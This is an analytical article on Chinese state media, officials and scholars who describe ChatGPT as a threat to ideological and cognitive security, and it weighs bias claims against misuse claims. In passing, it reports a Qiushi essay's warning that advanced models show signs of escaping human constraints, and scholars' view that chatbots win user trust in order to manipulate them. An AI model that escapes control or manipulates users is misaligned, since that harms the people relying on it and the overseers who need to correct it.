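# Chinese state media and scholars on ChatGPT as a threat to ideological and cognitive security

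## What state media and officials have said since 2023

Since early 2023, Chinese state media, security officials and academics have argued that ChatGPT and other Western language models spread American values and narratives to their users. They consider this a threat to China's political order and describe it in terms of a national security doctrine Xi Jinping introduced in 2014.

Chinese writers make this charge in two versions, which they often conflate. The bias claim is that a Western model's own answers favour US values because of the text it learned from and how its makers trained it. The misuse claim is that hostile actors use language models, whatever the models' own leanings, to mass-produce propaganda against China. The two claims need different evidence and call for different remedies. Keeping ChatGPT out of China deals with the bias problem inside the country but does almost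 nothing about misuse, since propagandists abroad do not need ChatGPT to have Chinese users.

### The doctrine and its terms

Xi's doctrine, the holistic approach to national security (总体国家安全观), extends national security beyond armies and borders to the economy, culture, technology, ecology and many other fields. Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service. His *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook* (the title uses another translation of the doctrine's name) reviews the doctrine's first ten years and counts the Hong Kong security law of 2020 and a new body of security legislation among its main results.

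The State Council Information Office (国务院新闻办公室) ranked political security above other fields in its 2025 white paper on national security, *新时代的中国国家安全*, which has a separate heading on the duty to put it first. Political security means the safety of Communist Party rule and of China's socialist system. A later chapter follows the same order, starting with the Party's ruling position and the socialist system, followed by the public's sense of well-being, development and territory. "Emerging fields", where one would expect to find AI, come last.

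Officials justify this ranking by arguing that the Party, the people and the state form one community, that all security work exists to protect the people, and that political security is the fundamental guarantee of the people's security. They conclude that anything that weakens the Party's hold on power harms everyone. Chinese officials who write about AI treat this reasoning as settled, though someone who rejects the first premise is unlikely to accept the conclusion.

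Ideological security, the protection of the Party's official beliefs and values from rival ones, is part of political security. Chen explicitly linked the two in an April 2026 article for *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, which Huazhong University of Science and Technology (华中科技大学) reprinted in *理论学习参考* (2026), a study bulletin of its propaganda department. He wrote that the struggle against subversion has to protect the security of the regime, the system and ideology. He also wanted the authorities to keep risks in other fields from spreading into political security, which allows a security official to treat almost any new consumer product, including a chatbot, as a political matter.

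Cognitive security (认知安全), a newer term, means protecting what a population perceives and believes from outside manipulation. Cognitive warfare (认知战) means organised efforts to change an opponent's perceptions and beliefs. Both overlap with an older concern, discursive power (话语权), the ability to set the terms in which people describe and judge a matter. Huazhong University's bulletin also includes two remarks by Xi that show how early this concern extended to the internet. In April 2016 he told a meeting on cybersecurity that the great powers were competing over ideas and discursive power as well as technology. In October 2024 he told the Politburo, as he had often said before, that the Party could not pass the test of long-term rule unless it passed the test of the internet.

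A language model learns from a training corpus, a very large body of text, by adjusting itself until it predicts well how the text continues. Later, in human feedback training, people rate the model's answers, and it learns to produce the kind they rate highly. People's values could enter the model through the choice of text or the raters' judgement, and Chinese scholars have based their argument on both possibilities.

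The outlets that have published this charge differ greatly in authority. *People's Daily* is the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, and its unsigned editorials are as close as a newspaper comes to stating the leadership's own views; signed articles by outside contributors carry less weight. *Qiushi* also belongs to the Central Committee, and *National security* (Table.Media, 2026) noted that readers generally treat what appears there as a political guideline for the Party. *Global Times* is a nationalist tabloid published by *People's Daily*. Its commentators often go further than the leadership does, and their articles commit the leadership to less. *China Daily* is the main state newspaper in English and writes largely for foreigners. An article by a minister in *Qiushi* therefore carries far more weight than a video from *China Daily*, the source of the bluntest attack on ChatGPT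 itself.

### 2023

In February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, *China Daily* warned on Weibo that the chatbot could help Washington spread disinformation. The paper made the same case in a video, citing an expert who said that a few articles can sway ChatGPT's answers. This is chiefly a bias claim, because the harm lies in what the model tells its users. It is also partly a misuse claim, because *China Daily* presents Washington as the beneficiary and perhaps as the one swaying the answers. The paper did not pursue another implication of the expert's point. If a few articles are enough, any government that can publish them, including Beijing, can sway the model, and there is no particular reason the result should always favour the United States.

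The same week, Nikkei Asia, a Japanese business publication, reported that Chinese regulators had told the large technology companies Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT to the public. According to the summary in The Weekend Leader's *China directs local internet giants not to use ChatGPT* (2023), the instruction covered both direct access and access through third parties. OpenAI had never opened the service to mainland China, so the regulators were blocking indirect ways to reach it.

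Nikkei Asia cited anonymous sources and described the motive as growing alarm in Beijing over the chatbot's uncensored replies. That concern is similar to the bias claim but not the same, since a model with no American slant would still have alarmed a censor if it answered questions that Chinese platforms have to refuse. Because regulators had sufficient reason to act on that concern alone, the instruction to Tencent and Ant is weaker evidence than it may seem that they had accepted *China Daily*'s argument.

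Sylvie Zhuang's *Police in China warn against ChatGPT 'rumours' and scams* reported one of the security apparatus's first comments on ChatGPT. Beijing police called the chatbot "fun" but warned that "villains" could use it to commit crimes. A fake government announcement blamed on ChatGPT had already circulated in the eastern city of Hangzhou. The police were concerned about domestic crime and did not mention foreign powers.

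*PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army, opened the military's public discussion of ChatGPT with an analysis of how the armed forces might use it. According to Zhang Tong's summary in *China's military kicks off debate on use of ChatGPT*, the analyst thought the software might make the armed forces more effective and considered information gathering and cognitive warfare promising uses. The misuse claim therefore had a counterpart in China's own military press from the start, since officers who expect language models to serve as weapons of persuasion have good reason to expect an opponent to use them the same way.

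In February 2023 *China Daily* warned that ChatGPT would help Washington mislead the world. On 12 April it published a video alleging that the United States ran a laboratory in Kazakhstan and was secretly studying there how viruses pass from camels to humans, with the intention of harming China. Macrina Wang (2023), in *Beijing Deploys ChatGPT to Advance 'Biolabs' Disinformation Narrative*, an investigation for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news outlets, found that the allegation was baseless and that the video cited ChatGPT as confirming it. One episode cannot refute the bias claim, which concerns a tendency across many answers, but a model that reliably repeated Washington's narratives would probably not have supported this allegation.

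In November 2023, *Global Times* carried a warning from the Ministry of State Security about the security risks of AI. In 2025 the ministry went further and described AI as a possible "ideological instigator", in the words of *Beijing Review*, an English-language state magazine. The phrase suggests the bias claim, because it treats the software itself as the agitator. But the ministry may equally have meant that someone could use AI to agitate, and the phrase alone doesn't settle which.

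### 2026

By 2026 officials were writing about AI in general, mostly in numbered lists of risks, which show how prominent ideology is among their concerns. *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防* (Ma Jun 马俊, 2026), a *Global Times* report on a January cybersecurity conference in Chengdu, named ten new challenges from generative AI. Ideological infiltration comes fifth, after polluted data, prohibited content, opaque workings and the abuse of capabilities, and before model defects, privacy leaks, deepfakes, intellectual property and liability. Ma attributed all ten to generative AI's inborn defects and listed abuse separately, so "infiltration" reads more naturally as a claim about bias, though he did not develop it. Wu Jiangxing, the engineer whose lecture Ma reported, was concerned with whether power companies, banks and government offices could trust AI enough to rely on it.

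Chen's article in *Qiushi* followed on 15 April. It covers national security as a whole and puts political security first, as the doctrine requires. Trivium China, in *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026), sorted the dangers he described into foreign-backed subversion, hegemonic coercion, separatism, terrorism, espionage and the technology contest between great powers. On ideology, Chen wrote that anti-China forces had not for a moment relaxed their strategy of westernising and dividing the country, and that their target was the leadership of the Party and the socialist system.

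The next sentence turns to AI but does not connect it to the previous subject. Chen presented AI as the leading technology in a contest that had reached the stage of close combat. He then described its role in the war of the United States and Israel against Iran, where it had helped to merge intelligence, support decisions, identify targets, assist in combat and shape cognition. The last of these, which Trivium China translated as "cognitive warfare", is the nearest he came to either version of the charge, and it concerns a battlefield in the Middle East. Elsewhere in the article, he wrote that China needs more AI, both to break through foreign technology blockades and to equip the ministry itself. Specialist coverage also emphasized military AI, as in the regulatory news service MLex's report *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026).

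The clearest official statement of the bias claim came on 1 September, at a press conference for the annual cybersecurity publicity week. Wang Lihong, deputy head of the cybersecurity coordination bureau at the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, listed five AI risks, which CCTV News (央视新闻) reported in full in *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). The first four are the technical fragility of models, loss of control over the most capable ones, the rise of agents that act on a user's computer, and misuse. The fifth is "technological hegemony", under which Wang accused "individual countries" (个别国家, a stock phrase that usually leaves the United States unnamed) of choking supply chains with export controls, publishing false test reports to discredit other countries' models, and exploiting their advantage in training corpora for value infiltration (价值观渗透), the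 gradual and unannounced spread of foreign values among a population.

Value infiltration thus takes up one clause in the last of five items, and Wang gave no example of it. The wording also blurs the difference between an advantage in training text and infiltration. The advantage reflects what people have written and put online, mostly for reasons unrelated to China, whereas infiltration is a deliberate act by a government. One could accept that English-language text dominates the corpora and tilts the answers but doubt that anybody planned it. Wang came closer to this more modest view under the first heading, which said that bias can enter a model's training data intentionally or unintentionally, but that passage was about discrimination and mentioned no country. The misuse Wang described under the fourth heading also involved no foreign enemy, only false and harmful content online, risky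 research in biology and genetics, and lost jobs.

Twelve days later Chen returned to the subject with an article entirely about AI. It appeared in *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), a magazine of the Cyberspace Administration, according to Caixin (财新) in *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026). Chen opened with the holistic approach and went through Xi's instructions on AI, one of which concerns its "value orientation". As translated by David Cowhig in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), Chen explained this phrase in terms of the well-being of humanity and people's hopes for a better life, rather than socialist values.

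Chen listed six risks from AI, which the financial news site 金融界 reproduced in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026). The first is to political security. Chen wrote that hostile forces and people with ulterior motives use deepfake audio and video, machine-written text and images, and automated armies of fake commenters to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk. He said they spread harmful information, stir up antagonism and wage a war of opinion and cognition against China, directly threatening its political security, its system and its ideological security. His claim here concerns the misuse of AI, and he does not allege under this heading that any model has a slant of its own.

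Chen introduced the item by saying that by June 2026 China's AI products had more than 500 million users and processed over 140 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. It is not obvious how these figures support his argument. They measure how many people read the answers of AI systems, which would matter a great deal if the answers were slanted, but a forger needs people who look at social media, whether or not they use AI. Perhaps Chen only meant that the tools are now everywhere.

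The remaining five risks are cyberattack, espionage, a lopsided technology race, disruption of social governance, and the transformation of war. Two of them touch on matters that the bias claim would cover. Under social governance, Chen mentioned that opaque algorithms and poisoned data could magnify existing social prejudices, but he did not attribute those prejudices to another country. Under espionage, he complained that Chinese users of foreign AI products enter sensitive information into them and so send Chinese data abroad. He did not warn about American values there, although that is where one would most expect such a warning. Little can be inferred from political security coming first on the list, because a minister of state security who follows the doctrine will put it first whatever the subject. Chen had already done so in an April article that did not connect AI with ideology.

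*Qiushi* took up AI again on 16 November in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on global governance under the byline Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). It says that deepfakes and algorithmic bias have made "cognitive manipulation" a real threat. Its examples are all of misuse. They include forged recordings of politicians that crossed borders in 2026, doctored footage of historical events, and false content that offenders mass-produced with open-source tools and that disturbed public opinion in several countries. Qing Yuan called the culprits lawbreakers, not hostile forces, and did not single China out as the victim. The essay also covers autonomous weapons and attacks on water and power systems, but Qing Yuan was more alarmed that advanced models show signs of escaping human constraints and might come to threaten human survival.

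The essay later brings up American values in a different context. Qing Yuan accused "individual countries" of bypassing the United Nations, forming small clubs and forcing a single standard of values on others. This complaint is about who writes international rules, and it doesn't depend on any view of what ChatGPT tells its users. The proposal that the "common values of humanity" should shape the values of AI is closer to the bias claim, because it presupposes that models have values and that somebody decides what they are. Qing Yuan also asked all countries to oppose the overextension of national security in the field of AI. The request is evidently aimed at American export controls, but it is somewhat at odds with a doctrine meant to extend national security to new fields.

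State media articles on AI risks can also omit ideology altogether. In *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, a signed article in *People's Daily* on 1 December, Zhang Hongshi (张洪石, 2026) named hallucination (a model's confident invention of facts), the abuse of data, deepfakes, loss of control and malicious use, and tied the last two to public safety and ethics. The article does not include ideology or cognition among the risks. Zhang runs the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, a provincial institution, and one signed article does not amount to a change in the Party's line. But it suggests that a contributor can write about AI safety in the Party's own newspaper without presenting AI as an ideological or cognitive threat.

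The emphasis clearly moved from the bias claim towards the misuse claim between *China Daily* in February 2023 and Chen in September 2026. The comparison is loose, however, because the first was a newspaper discussing one American product and the second was a minister discussing AI in general. Wang was also still making the bias claim less than two weeks before Chen's article came out. Some of the apparent change may reflect differences between offices. The Cyberspace Administration regulates what Chinese models may generate, so it has reason to think about training text, while the Ministry of State Security looks for foreign enemies and will tend to see them behind AI's threats. Chen's two articles of 2026 offer a fairer test because the speaker is the same. Between April and September, he added AI to his account of political subversion as a weapon that other people use.

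## The scholars' argument that Western models carry American values

Officials who accuse Western models of spreading American values have said little about how this happens. Chinese academics, many of them at schools of Marxism or military institutions, have written papers that together make a four-step argument. First, a model learns from text that is mostly English and Western. Second, an American company trains it further and decides which answers it should prefer. Third, the resulting answers sound neutral. Fourth, users believe them, and some lose faith in the Party's account of the world. The conclusion depends on every step, since later training could correct a slant in the original text and users could disbelieve a slanted answer.

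Wang Qianyi (2024), who works at a school of Marxism in Shaanxi, sums up most of this argument in *Mechanism, Logic and Governance of Ideological Risk*: ideological risk originates in data, grows worse through algorithms and spills over from the model. "Data" refers to the corpus, "algorithms" to the company's choices, and the spillover to the effects on people who read the answers. The paper traces the risk to the "logic of capital" rather than to America alone, and holds that logic responsible for endless entertainment, a fetish for everything digital, and "digital colonisation". The first two could come equally from a Chinese company seeking profit.

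### The corpus

English is usually said to make up more than 92.6 per cent of ChatGPT's training corpus and Chinese less than 0.1 per cent. Li Dong, an engineer at the library of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, repeated these figures in *建设新时代中国特色中文人工智能语料库的思考* (2024), citing a news article. Chen Dongheng and Xu Yan of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences had already given the Chinese share in *PLA Daily* in April 2023, in a piece that Irene Zhang translated in part in *The PLA on Generative AI + NYC Meetup!* (2023). The figure for Chinese therefore describes, at best, an early version of ChatGPT.

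Li Dong argued that a model's training data largely determines the political stance of its answers. Chinese and Western cultures have different origins, he wrote, and a model trained on English Wikipedia, news reports, social media and forum posts will give a partial view of China. Chinese users who talk to it, even in Chinese, may absorb that view without noticing and begin to doubt their nation's worth. He feared that this would spread "universal values" and "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of history that undermine its own. The only actual case he gave was one of misuse, not of this kind of influence. In 2023 police in Gansu province caught a man who had used ChatGPT to invent false stories and spread them online.

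A mostly English corpus plausibly tilts a model towards views common in English. But a language's share of the corpus is a poor measure of how common an opinion is in it. English text includes *China Daily* and a great deal of criticism of the United States, and even a thousandth of an enormous corpus may be a lot of Chinese text. For a question about Tibet, what matters is the balance of views in the text about Tibet, which language totals do not show.

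Li Dong proposes a national corpus as the remedy. The state would vet every text by political criteria and take current-affairs material from sources such as Xuexi Qiangguo, a study platform created by the Party's propaganda department. Anyone could use the corpus for free, and he hoped it would gradually become the basic Chinese-language training data for models worldwide. If training text determines a model's stance, this is a sensible way to change the stance of foreign models. The proposal also shows that he objects to the particular values a model carries, since his own corpus would carry values by design.

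### Training and discursive power

*A Reshaped World?* (2023), by Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong of Huaqiao University, gave the fullest account of who controls a model's stance. It appeared in a Chinese journal of international security seven months after ChatGPT's release. Huang and Yao distinguished discursive power from technical power, which comes from the technology itself, and institutional power, which comes from influence over international bodies and standards. They considered discursive power the least conspicuous of the three but thought a country needed all of them to protect its interests.

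The scholars argue that ChatGPT joins discursive power to technology because it shapes opinion through conversation with a machine. In their view, whoever sets the algorithms holds discursive power, because they can influence what goes into the machine and which outputs it tends to produce. The scholars called the resulting ideological penetration subtler than that of any earlier contest between powers. This is understandable, since newspaper readers know who publishes the paper and can buy another, while a chatbot's user sees a single answer with no visible editor.

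Human feedback training does give a company this kind of control, because the company recruits the raters and tells them what a good answer looks like. Huang and Yao described the procedure but offered no evidence of what OpenAI had told its raters about China. OpenAI could have asked them to reward American views, balance, or a refusal to take sides.

Huang and Yao's examples of bias also fit poorly with their claim about control. Users had found that ChatGPT played down the contributions of Black women and belittled certain political figures. Huang and Yao blamed prejudiced material online, which developers lack the technical means and the money to remove completely. If developers cannot remove prejudices that embarrass them, they have less control over the model's preferences than the theory of discursive power implies. Huang and Yao added that a country that dominates international network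 data could deliberately pollute the databases from which models learn, but they gave no example.

When the paper returns to ideology, it argues that users reveal their interests, their way of speaking and sometimes their identity to ChatGPT. A hostile state could use this information to profile whole groups and tailor its propaganda to each, instead of sending everyone the same message. This is a claim about misuse, and it assumes that the state can obtain the conversations. Huang and Yao also expected countries on guard against disinformation to blame foreign enemies for disorder in their own public opinion, a remark that applies to China as much as to any other country.

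The scholars' remedies are mostly industrial policy. They want a national AI development committee, shared data and computing power, more specialists (including recruits from abroad), and an organisation through which China would develop large models with other countries and gain a say over international standards. Only one group of proposals directly concerns values. To keep biased values from entering a model during training, developers would report their training data to the government and official reviewers would inspect the model's output, with the results affecting the company's credit rating and taxes. This would work on companies that Chinese regulators can reach, but OpenAI is outside their reach.

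### Answers that sound neutral

The argument depends on the slant being hard to see, because readers can discount an openly partisan answer. In *The Western Ideal of “Technological Neutrality” and the “Guardian” Paradox*, Shang and Liu (2025) attacked the idea that technology has no values, which they said the West preaches when it wants to sell abroad. They argued that ChatGPT defends Western systems of government and disparages those of countries unfriendly to the West. Yang Xiaotong of Zhejiang University similarly argued in *生成式人工智能的意识形态隐喻及其具象化风险应对* (2025) that training data, algorithms and interface design all carry ideology while appearing technically neutral.

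Three authors at the National University of Defense Technology, a military university in Changsha, tried to say how values pass unnoticed. Li, Huang and Gu (2024), in *Research on the Issues of Infiltration of Values in Natural Language Processing*, named four ways:

- data feeding, which puts values into the model along with its text;
- showing weakness, by which the model wins trust through modesty;
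- self-optimisation, as the model goes on adjusting its answers;
- the "language landscape", a linguists' term for the writing on signs and in other public places, which here presumably means the language that surrounds a user online.

Li and colleagues argued that once the values have spread, they harden through unspoken instruction, divisions within knowledge and a loss of contact with practice. The authors called their method descriptive and ran no experiment, so the four ways classify what might happen but do not measure how often it does.

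Showing weakness is the least obvious of the four, and Qiu explained it at more length in *The Weapon of the Strong*. A model may admit the limits of its knowledge, defer to human values or show its defects. Users then trust it more, which Qiu thought could lead to emotional manipulation and "cognitive colonisation". This is partly plausible, since people tend to trust an adviser who admits to not knowing. But it leaves a developer with no way to answer the charge, because a claim to objectivity is treated as hiding a slant and an admission of possible bias as lowering users' guard. Since the theory counts both as infiltration, it needs some independent way of detecting the values concerned.

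### From answer to belief

*On challenges of AI to cognitive security and safety* (Huang, Zheng and Shang, 2023) is the most useful paper for the final step. It was submitted in April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and revised a year later. It divides a person's mind into three domains that do not overlap. The belief domain holds propositions the person accepts, the doubt domain holds those the person has encountered but is unsure of, and the unknown domain holds those the person has never encountered. Cognitive confrontation consists of moving propositions from one domain to another.

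Their example is the colour of an object. For someone who has never seen or heard of the object, the proposition that it is red lies in the unknown domain. When somebody says that it is red, the proposition moves into doubt. The person then sees the object and believes that it is red. If somebody later mentions that a red lamp may have been shining on it at the time, the proposition returns to doubt, even though the object has not changed and nobody has claimed that it is another colour.

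Huang and colleagues concluded that one side can publish carefully made information to change what the other side believes, doubts and does not know, while steering its own population in the same way. The example shows why a security official might worry about a chatbot even if it converts nobody. Ideological security suffers as soon as people begin to doubt what schools and newspapers have taught them to believe, and a model can raise that doubt just by repeatedly mentioning something, like the lamp in the example. A Chinese official who warns that ChatGPT's answers are slanted is using the same method to raise doubts about ChatGPT.

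The paper does not say how often such movements occur or how long they last. Its argument also applies equally to rumours, forged videos and school textbooks, and when Huang and colleagues discussed generative AI, they focused mainly on criminals who use it to produce disinformation. In their example, hearsay produces only doubt, and conviction comes from seeing for oneself. People cannot see for themselves most of what a chatbot tells them about politics, so if they believe it, they must do so on trust.

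Several authors have therefore written about users' trust in chatbots. Chen and Xu warned in *PLA Daily* that a free and helpful assistant becomes a "close friend" that people confide in, and that it then influences them without their noticing. Liao (2026), in *The Technical Opportunities and Democratic Challenges of Large Language Models*, argued that people project feelings onto chatbots, credit them with empathy and so trust them more than is reasonable. Liao saw this danger in Chinese as well as American products. A footnote in the paper reports that the Chinese models DeepSeek and Doubao and the American model ChatGPT gave different responses to a moral dilemma, and Liao inferred that their standpoints differ.

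Some evidence suggests that Chinese students trust ChatGPT. Song (2025), in *ChatGPT in Political Education*, had 207 undergraduates at two institutions in East China read ChatGPT's answers to questions about AI cooperation between China and South-East Asian countries. The students then commented on whether the answers were more trustworthy than Baidu, the Chinese search engine, whether they could replace professional teaching, and whether they helped students understand the subject. Software scored the comments by subtracting the number of negative words from the number of positive ones. Most comments were favourable, and "comprehensive" was the most common word of praise, though the students were more doubtful about replacing teachers. Five lecturers and professors read the same answers and found them shallow. One warned that a "technological hegemon" might use large models for ideological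 penetration.

Song measured what students said about the answers but did not ask whether the answers had changed their minds. The subject, digital infrastructure in Laos, was also uncontroversial. A student who finds ChatGPT comprehensive on that subject may well still reject what it says about Taiwan.

### Chen and Sun's analysis of ChatGPT's answers

Most of these papers assume that ChatGPT is slanted against China. In *Research on the Construction of ChatGPT's Discourse Concerning China*, Chen Jiyin and Sun Yueqin (2026) set out to show this from ChatGPT's responses. They chose representative keywords connected with "socialism with Chinese characteristics", the Party's name for its system, and asked ChatGPT about them in conversation. They studied the responses with corpus software and the critical discourse analysis of Norman Fairclough, a British linguist. Fairclough's method works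 on three levels: the text itself, the practices by which people produce and interpret it, and the social relations of power around it.

In the text, Chen and Sun found three negative narratives about China, concerning authoritarian rule, human rights, and threat and conflict, and concluded that these reproduced a Western ideological bias. On the second level, they looked at how ChatGPT presented its claims. It mixed reported speech with unattributed statements, so no one was accountable for them. It also set out points for and against and then combined them, which Chen and Sun compared to Hegel's dialectic. They thought this made the text more persuasive and concealed its position. On the social level, they attributed the result to Western-dominated datasets, the way AI produces text, and the political and capitalist ideologies of the United States and the West. They concluded that ChatGPT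 had become an agent of Western ideology, hidden behind intelligent technology.

A study of this kind can usefully show that certain narratives occur in ChatGPT's answers and how the wording presents them, which is more than most of the literature offers. But Chen and Sun's abstract reports no comparison with other models or other languages, and the narratives are hard to interpret without one. Much scholarship on Chinese politics deals with authoritarian rule and human rights, so a model that never mentioned either would also be slanted. Calling the answers biased requires some idea of what an unbiased answer would contain. The points for and against raise the same difficulty as the modest chatbot, because if a balanced answer is treated as hiding a bias and a one-sided answer as showing it, no answer could count in ChatGPT's favour.

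Chen and Sun could have put the same keywords to a Chinese model to see whether the narratives are peculiar to ChatGPT, and asked parallel questions about American politics to see whether ChatGPT is harder on China than on other countries. In *Red AI?*, Zhou and Zhang (2023) asked GPT models the same questions about both countries in English and in simplified Chinese, which helps to separate the influence of the language from that of the company. Chen and Sun had no agreed standard to follow. In *听其言，观其行*, Lü Liyuan and colleagues at Tsinghua University (2025) reviewed how researchers study the value leanings of large models and found that the field still had no systematic methodology.

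The social-level explanation is an interpretation. Chen and Sun did not vary the model's dataset, training or owner, so they could not test which of these had produced the narratives. An analysis of texts also cannot show whether anyone believed the narratives.

### Slant without intent

By calling ChatGPT an agent, Chen and Sun went beyond describing what it writes and implied that it serves someone. But slanted output does not prove intent, and Washington could use even an unslanted model for propaganda. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong's analysis of cognitive warfare in *生成式人工智能对国际安全的影响* (2025) does not depend on the model being slanted. They argued that states can use generative AI to produce propaganda quickly and in bulk, and that this material then evolves beyond what people would have written and pollutes information for a long time.

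Guo Yonghu and Zhang Hanyu of Jilin University accused the United States of hostile intent in a 2023 article for a journal of the United Front, the network through which the Party cultivates allies outside its ranks. Crain translated long extracts in *America's Cognitive Warfare Against China*. Guo and Zhang argued that Washington had turned to covert infiltration through films, news, influential individuals and academic exchange because trade restrictions, military pressure and diplomatic isolation had failed to stop China's rise. They wrote that the aim was to destroy the Chinese people's beliefs and bring about a "colour revolution", a popular uprising that Beijing blames on foreign instigators.

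They claimed that the US National Security Strategy of 2022 had put cognitive warfare on the same level as physical combat. They gave no page number, and Crain found it difficult to match the claim to the document's language. Their historical evidence is more specific. They wrote that after the Tibetan uprising of 1959, the United States Information Agency spread a distorted account of events and the CIA helped pay for a book on the subject. If this is true, Washington has waged propaganda campaigns against China and might do so again, but it is not evidence of how OpenAI trains its models.

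Only a few lines of the extracts discuss ChatGPT itself. Guo and Zhang had no doubts about American hostility, but they described American use of ChatGPT for cognitive operations only as a possibility, writing that it would help anti-China discourse penetrate further. They did state as fact that ChatGPT's answers essentially support America's vilification of China.

In April 2023, Wang Wenbo, a columnist for a PLA social media brand, went further. He took the CIA's statement that it would use tools like ChatGPT in intelligence work as all but an admission of plans to turn AI against other countries. Irene Zhang noticed that the same column accused Reuters of releasing thirty deepfake videos during a crisis between India and Pakistan, when Reuters had identified and reported on them. In any case, an intelligence service doesn't decide what a chatbot tells other people just by using it.

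Huang and Yao's account of power is also hard to reconcile with the idea that Washington is in charge. They wrote that technology giants such as Google and Microsoft hold the core technologies of generative AI, that governments find it hard to get involved, and that such companies may hijack state power. On that view, the discursive power in ChatGPT belongs primarily to OpenAI, and separate evidence would be needed to show that the company uses it on the American government's behalf.

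## Chinese and foreign authors who read the matter differently

Some Chinese authors who think ChatGPT's answers may be slanted still want China to use it. Others, in China and abroad, attribute the danger or the alarm to the profit motive, to rivalry between two powers, or to the Party's dislike of answers it has not approved. The disagreement matters for policy because measures that work against an American plot may do nothing about the profit motive.

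### A tool as well as a threat

Jane Cai's *Beijing must harness AI to boost China’s image on the ‘global stage’* describes an article published under the byline Li Chunyan in *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School, which trains Party officials. Li urged propaganda officials to make better use of ChatGPT and similar applications to gain discursive power. Foreign media, Li argued, were already good at using AI to lead international discussion, and Chinese media needed the same skills to find their audiences abroad and improve their messages. The idea had some authority behind it, since Xi had told the Politburo in 2019 to apply AI to gathering, producing and distributing news.

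Li Chunyan did not consider the tools neutral, and wanted editors and reporters to check their content more closely to make up for the "value defects" of machine-written text. This assumes that editors can recognise the slant. Chen and Sun would presumably disagree, since they think ChatGPT hides its position behind balanced prose. But a propaganda official would easily recognise the narratives they found, which concern authoritarian rule and human rights. Ordinary users have no editor to check the text for them, so it would be consistent to let newspapers use ChatGPT while keeping it from the public.

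The proposal is harder to reconcile with the misuse claim. Li Chunyan wanted China to use AI to influence foreign opinion, which is close to what Chen Yixin accuses hostile forces of doing to China. An article published openly is different, though, from large numbers of fake commenters. Chinese propagandists may also find domestic products less useful for this. When the South China Morning Post asked several Chinese chatbots political questions, they avoided the questions or sent them for a security review.

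Kong Dechen and Hou Yong of Jiangnan University's school of Marxism argued in *Ideological Governance of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that generative AI can help the Party's ideological work in three ways: the content it generates breaks up information monopolies, the way it spreads information gets people out of "cocoons" in which they see only what they already like, and easy access narrows the gap between the well informed and everyone else. They also warned of five risks: biased algorithms that are hard to supervise, leaks of private data, manipulation of public opinion, a digital divide that keeps some people from expressing themselves, and the pursuit of profit.

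None of these risks requires a foreign enemy, and Kong and Hou recommended domestic remedies: better algorithms, data protection, guidance of public opinion, wider access and limits on capital. The first gain they listed, the breaking up of information monopolies, may be a risk from the Party's point of view. Its own media dominate political news in China, and a chatbot could break up that monopoly too.

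### Capital rather than America

Liu Weibing (2024), an associate professor at Fudan University's school of Marxism, asked why a technology that ought to be neutral has an ideological slant. In *The Generation Logic and Scientific Prevention of Ideological Risks*, he answered that the ideology comes from how people use the technology. He took this distinction between a technology and its use from Marx, who wrote in *Capital* that workers had to learn to distinguish machinery from capitalists' use of it, and to direct their attacks at that use.

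Liu argued that capital's preferences are built into a model during its production and reproduced in its answers. Companies select, label and clean the data with profit as their standard. Engineers then write the algorithms, but they generally carry out the wishes of the company, which employs them and judges them by what they earn for it.

Liu also blamed the "abuse" of technology, by which he meant companies pushing AI into so much of daily life that people come to equate it with science and authority. People then care more about results than about the reasoning that led to them. This differs from the misuse claim because it can happen without a propagandist.

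If Liu is right, a Chinese model could carry the same risk, and replacing ChatGPT with one would change who profits without removing the cause. Chinese technology companies also employ their engineers and need revenue, and Liu's argument does not depend on a company's nationality. When he described how feeds tailored to users' tastes crowd out the Party's message, he named Weibo, WeChat, Douyin and Xiaohongshu, all of them Chinese.

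Liu therefore proposes a "socialist application logic", under which the Party restrains capital and directs AI towards the free development of everyone. Developers would hold back data whose ideological risks they could not predict, build algorithms that check other algorithms, and explain to officials where their data came from. This would work only if the Party had no special interest of its own. Liu believes that it has none, but engineers working under its direction are still carrying out the Party's wishes.

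Those who blame America could object that profit may explain why a chatbot flatters its users, but not why it would be critical of China in particular, since a company that wanted Chinese customers would have good reason to please Beijing. Liu himself did not entirely give up the foreign explanation, writing in passing that some Western countries use their technology and capital to infiltrate China ideologically, though he gave no example.

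### A security dilemma

Jinghan Zeng's *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025) applies the idea of a security dilemma to generative AI. A security dilemma arises when one state takes steps to make itself safer and a rival, unable to tell whether those steps are defensive, feels threatened and responds in kind. Both states may end up less secure, even if neither intends harm. Arms races are the usual example.

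His sequence begins with ChatGPT's success, which made China anxious about losing ground in technology and strategy and about its ideological and regime security. China responded by regulating generative AI to preserve stability at home while improving its own technology. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek then made the United States anxious and intensified the race between the two countries.

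American reactions to DeepSeek fit the last part of the sequence. Valentin Weber (2025) wrote in the *Journal of Democracy* that Meta immediately assembled a team to find out how DeepSeek had done so much with so little. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that NASA and the US Navy told employees not to use it, and that Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea blocked it or banned it from government devices. Those four governments were worried about how the app handled data, which is closer to Chen Yixin's complaint about Chinese users sending sensitive information abroad than to the fear of foreign values. Xiao Qian, in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, suggested that the narrowing gap between the two countries may help explain the anxiety in Washington.

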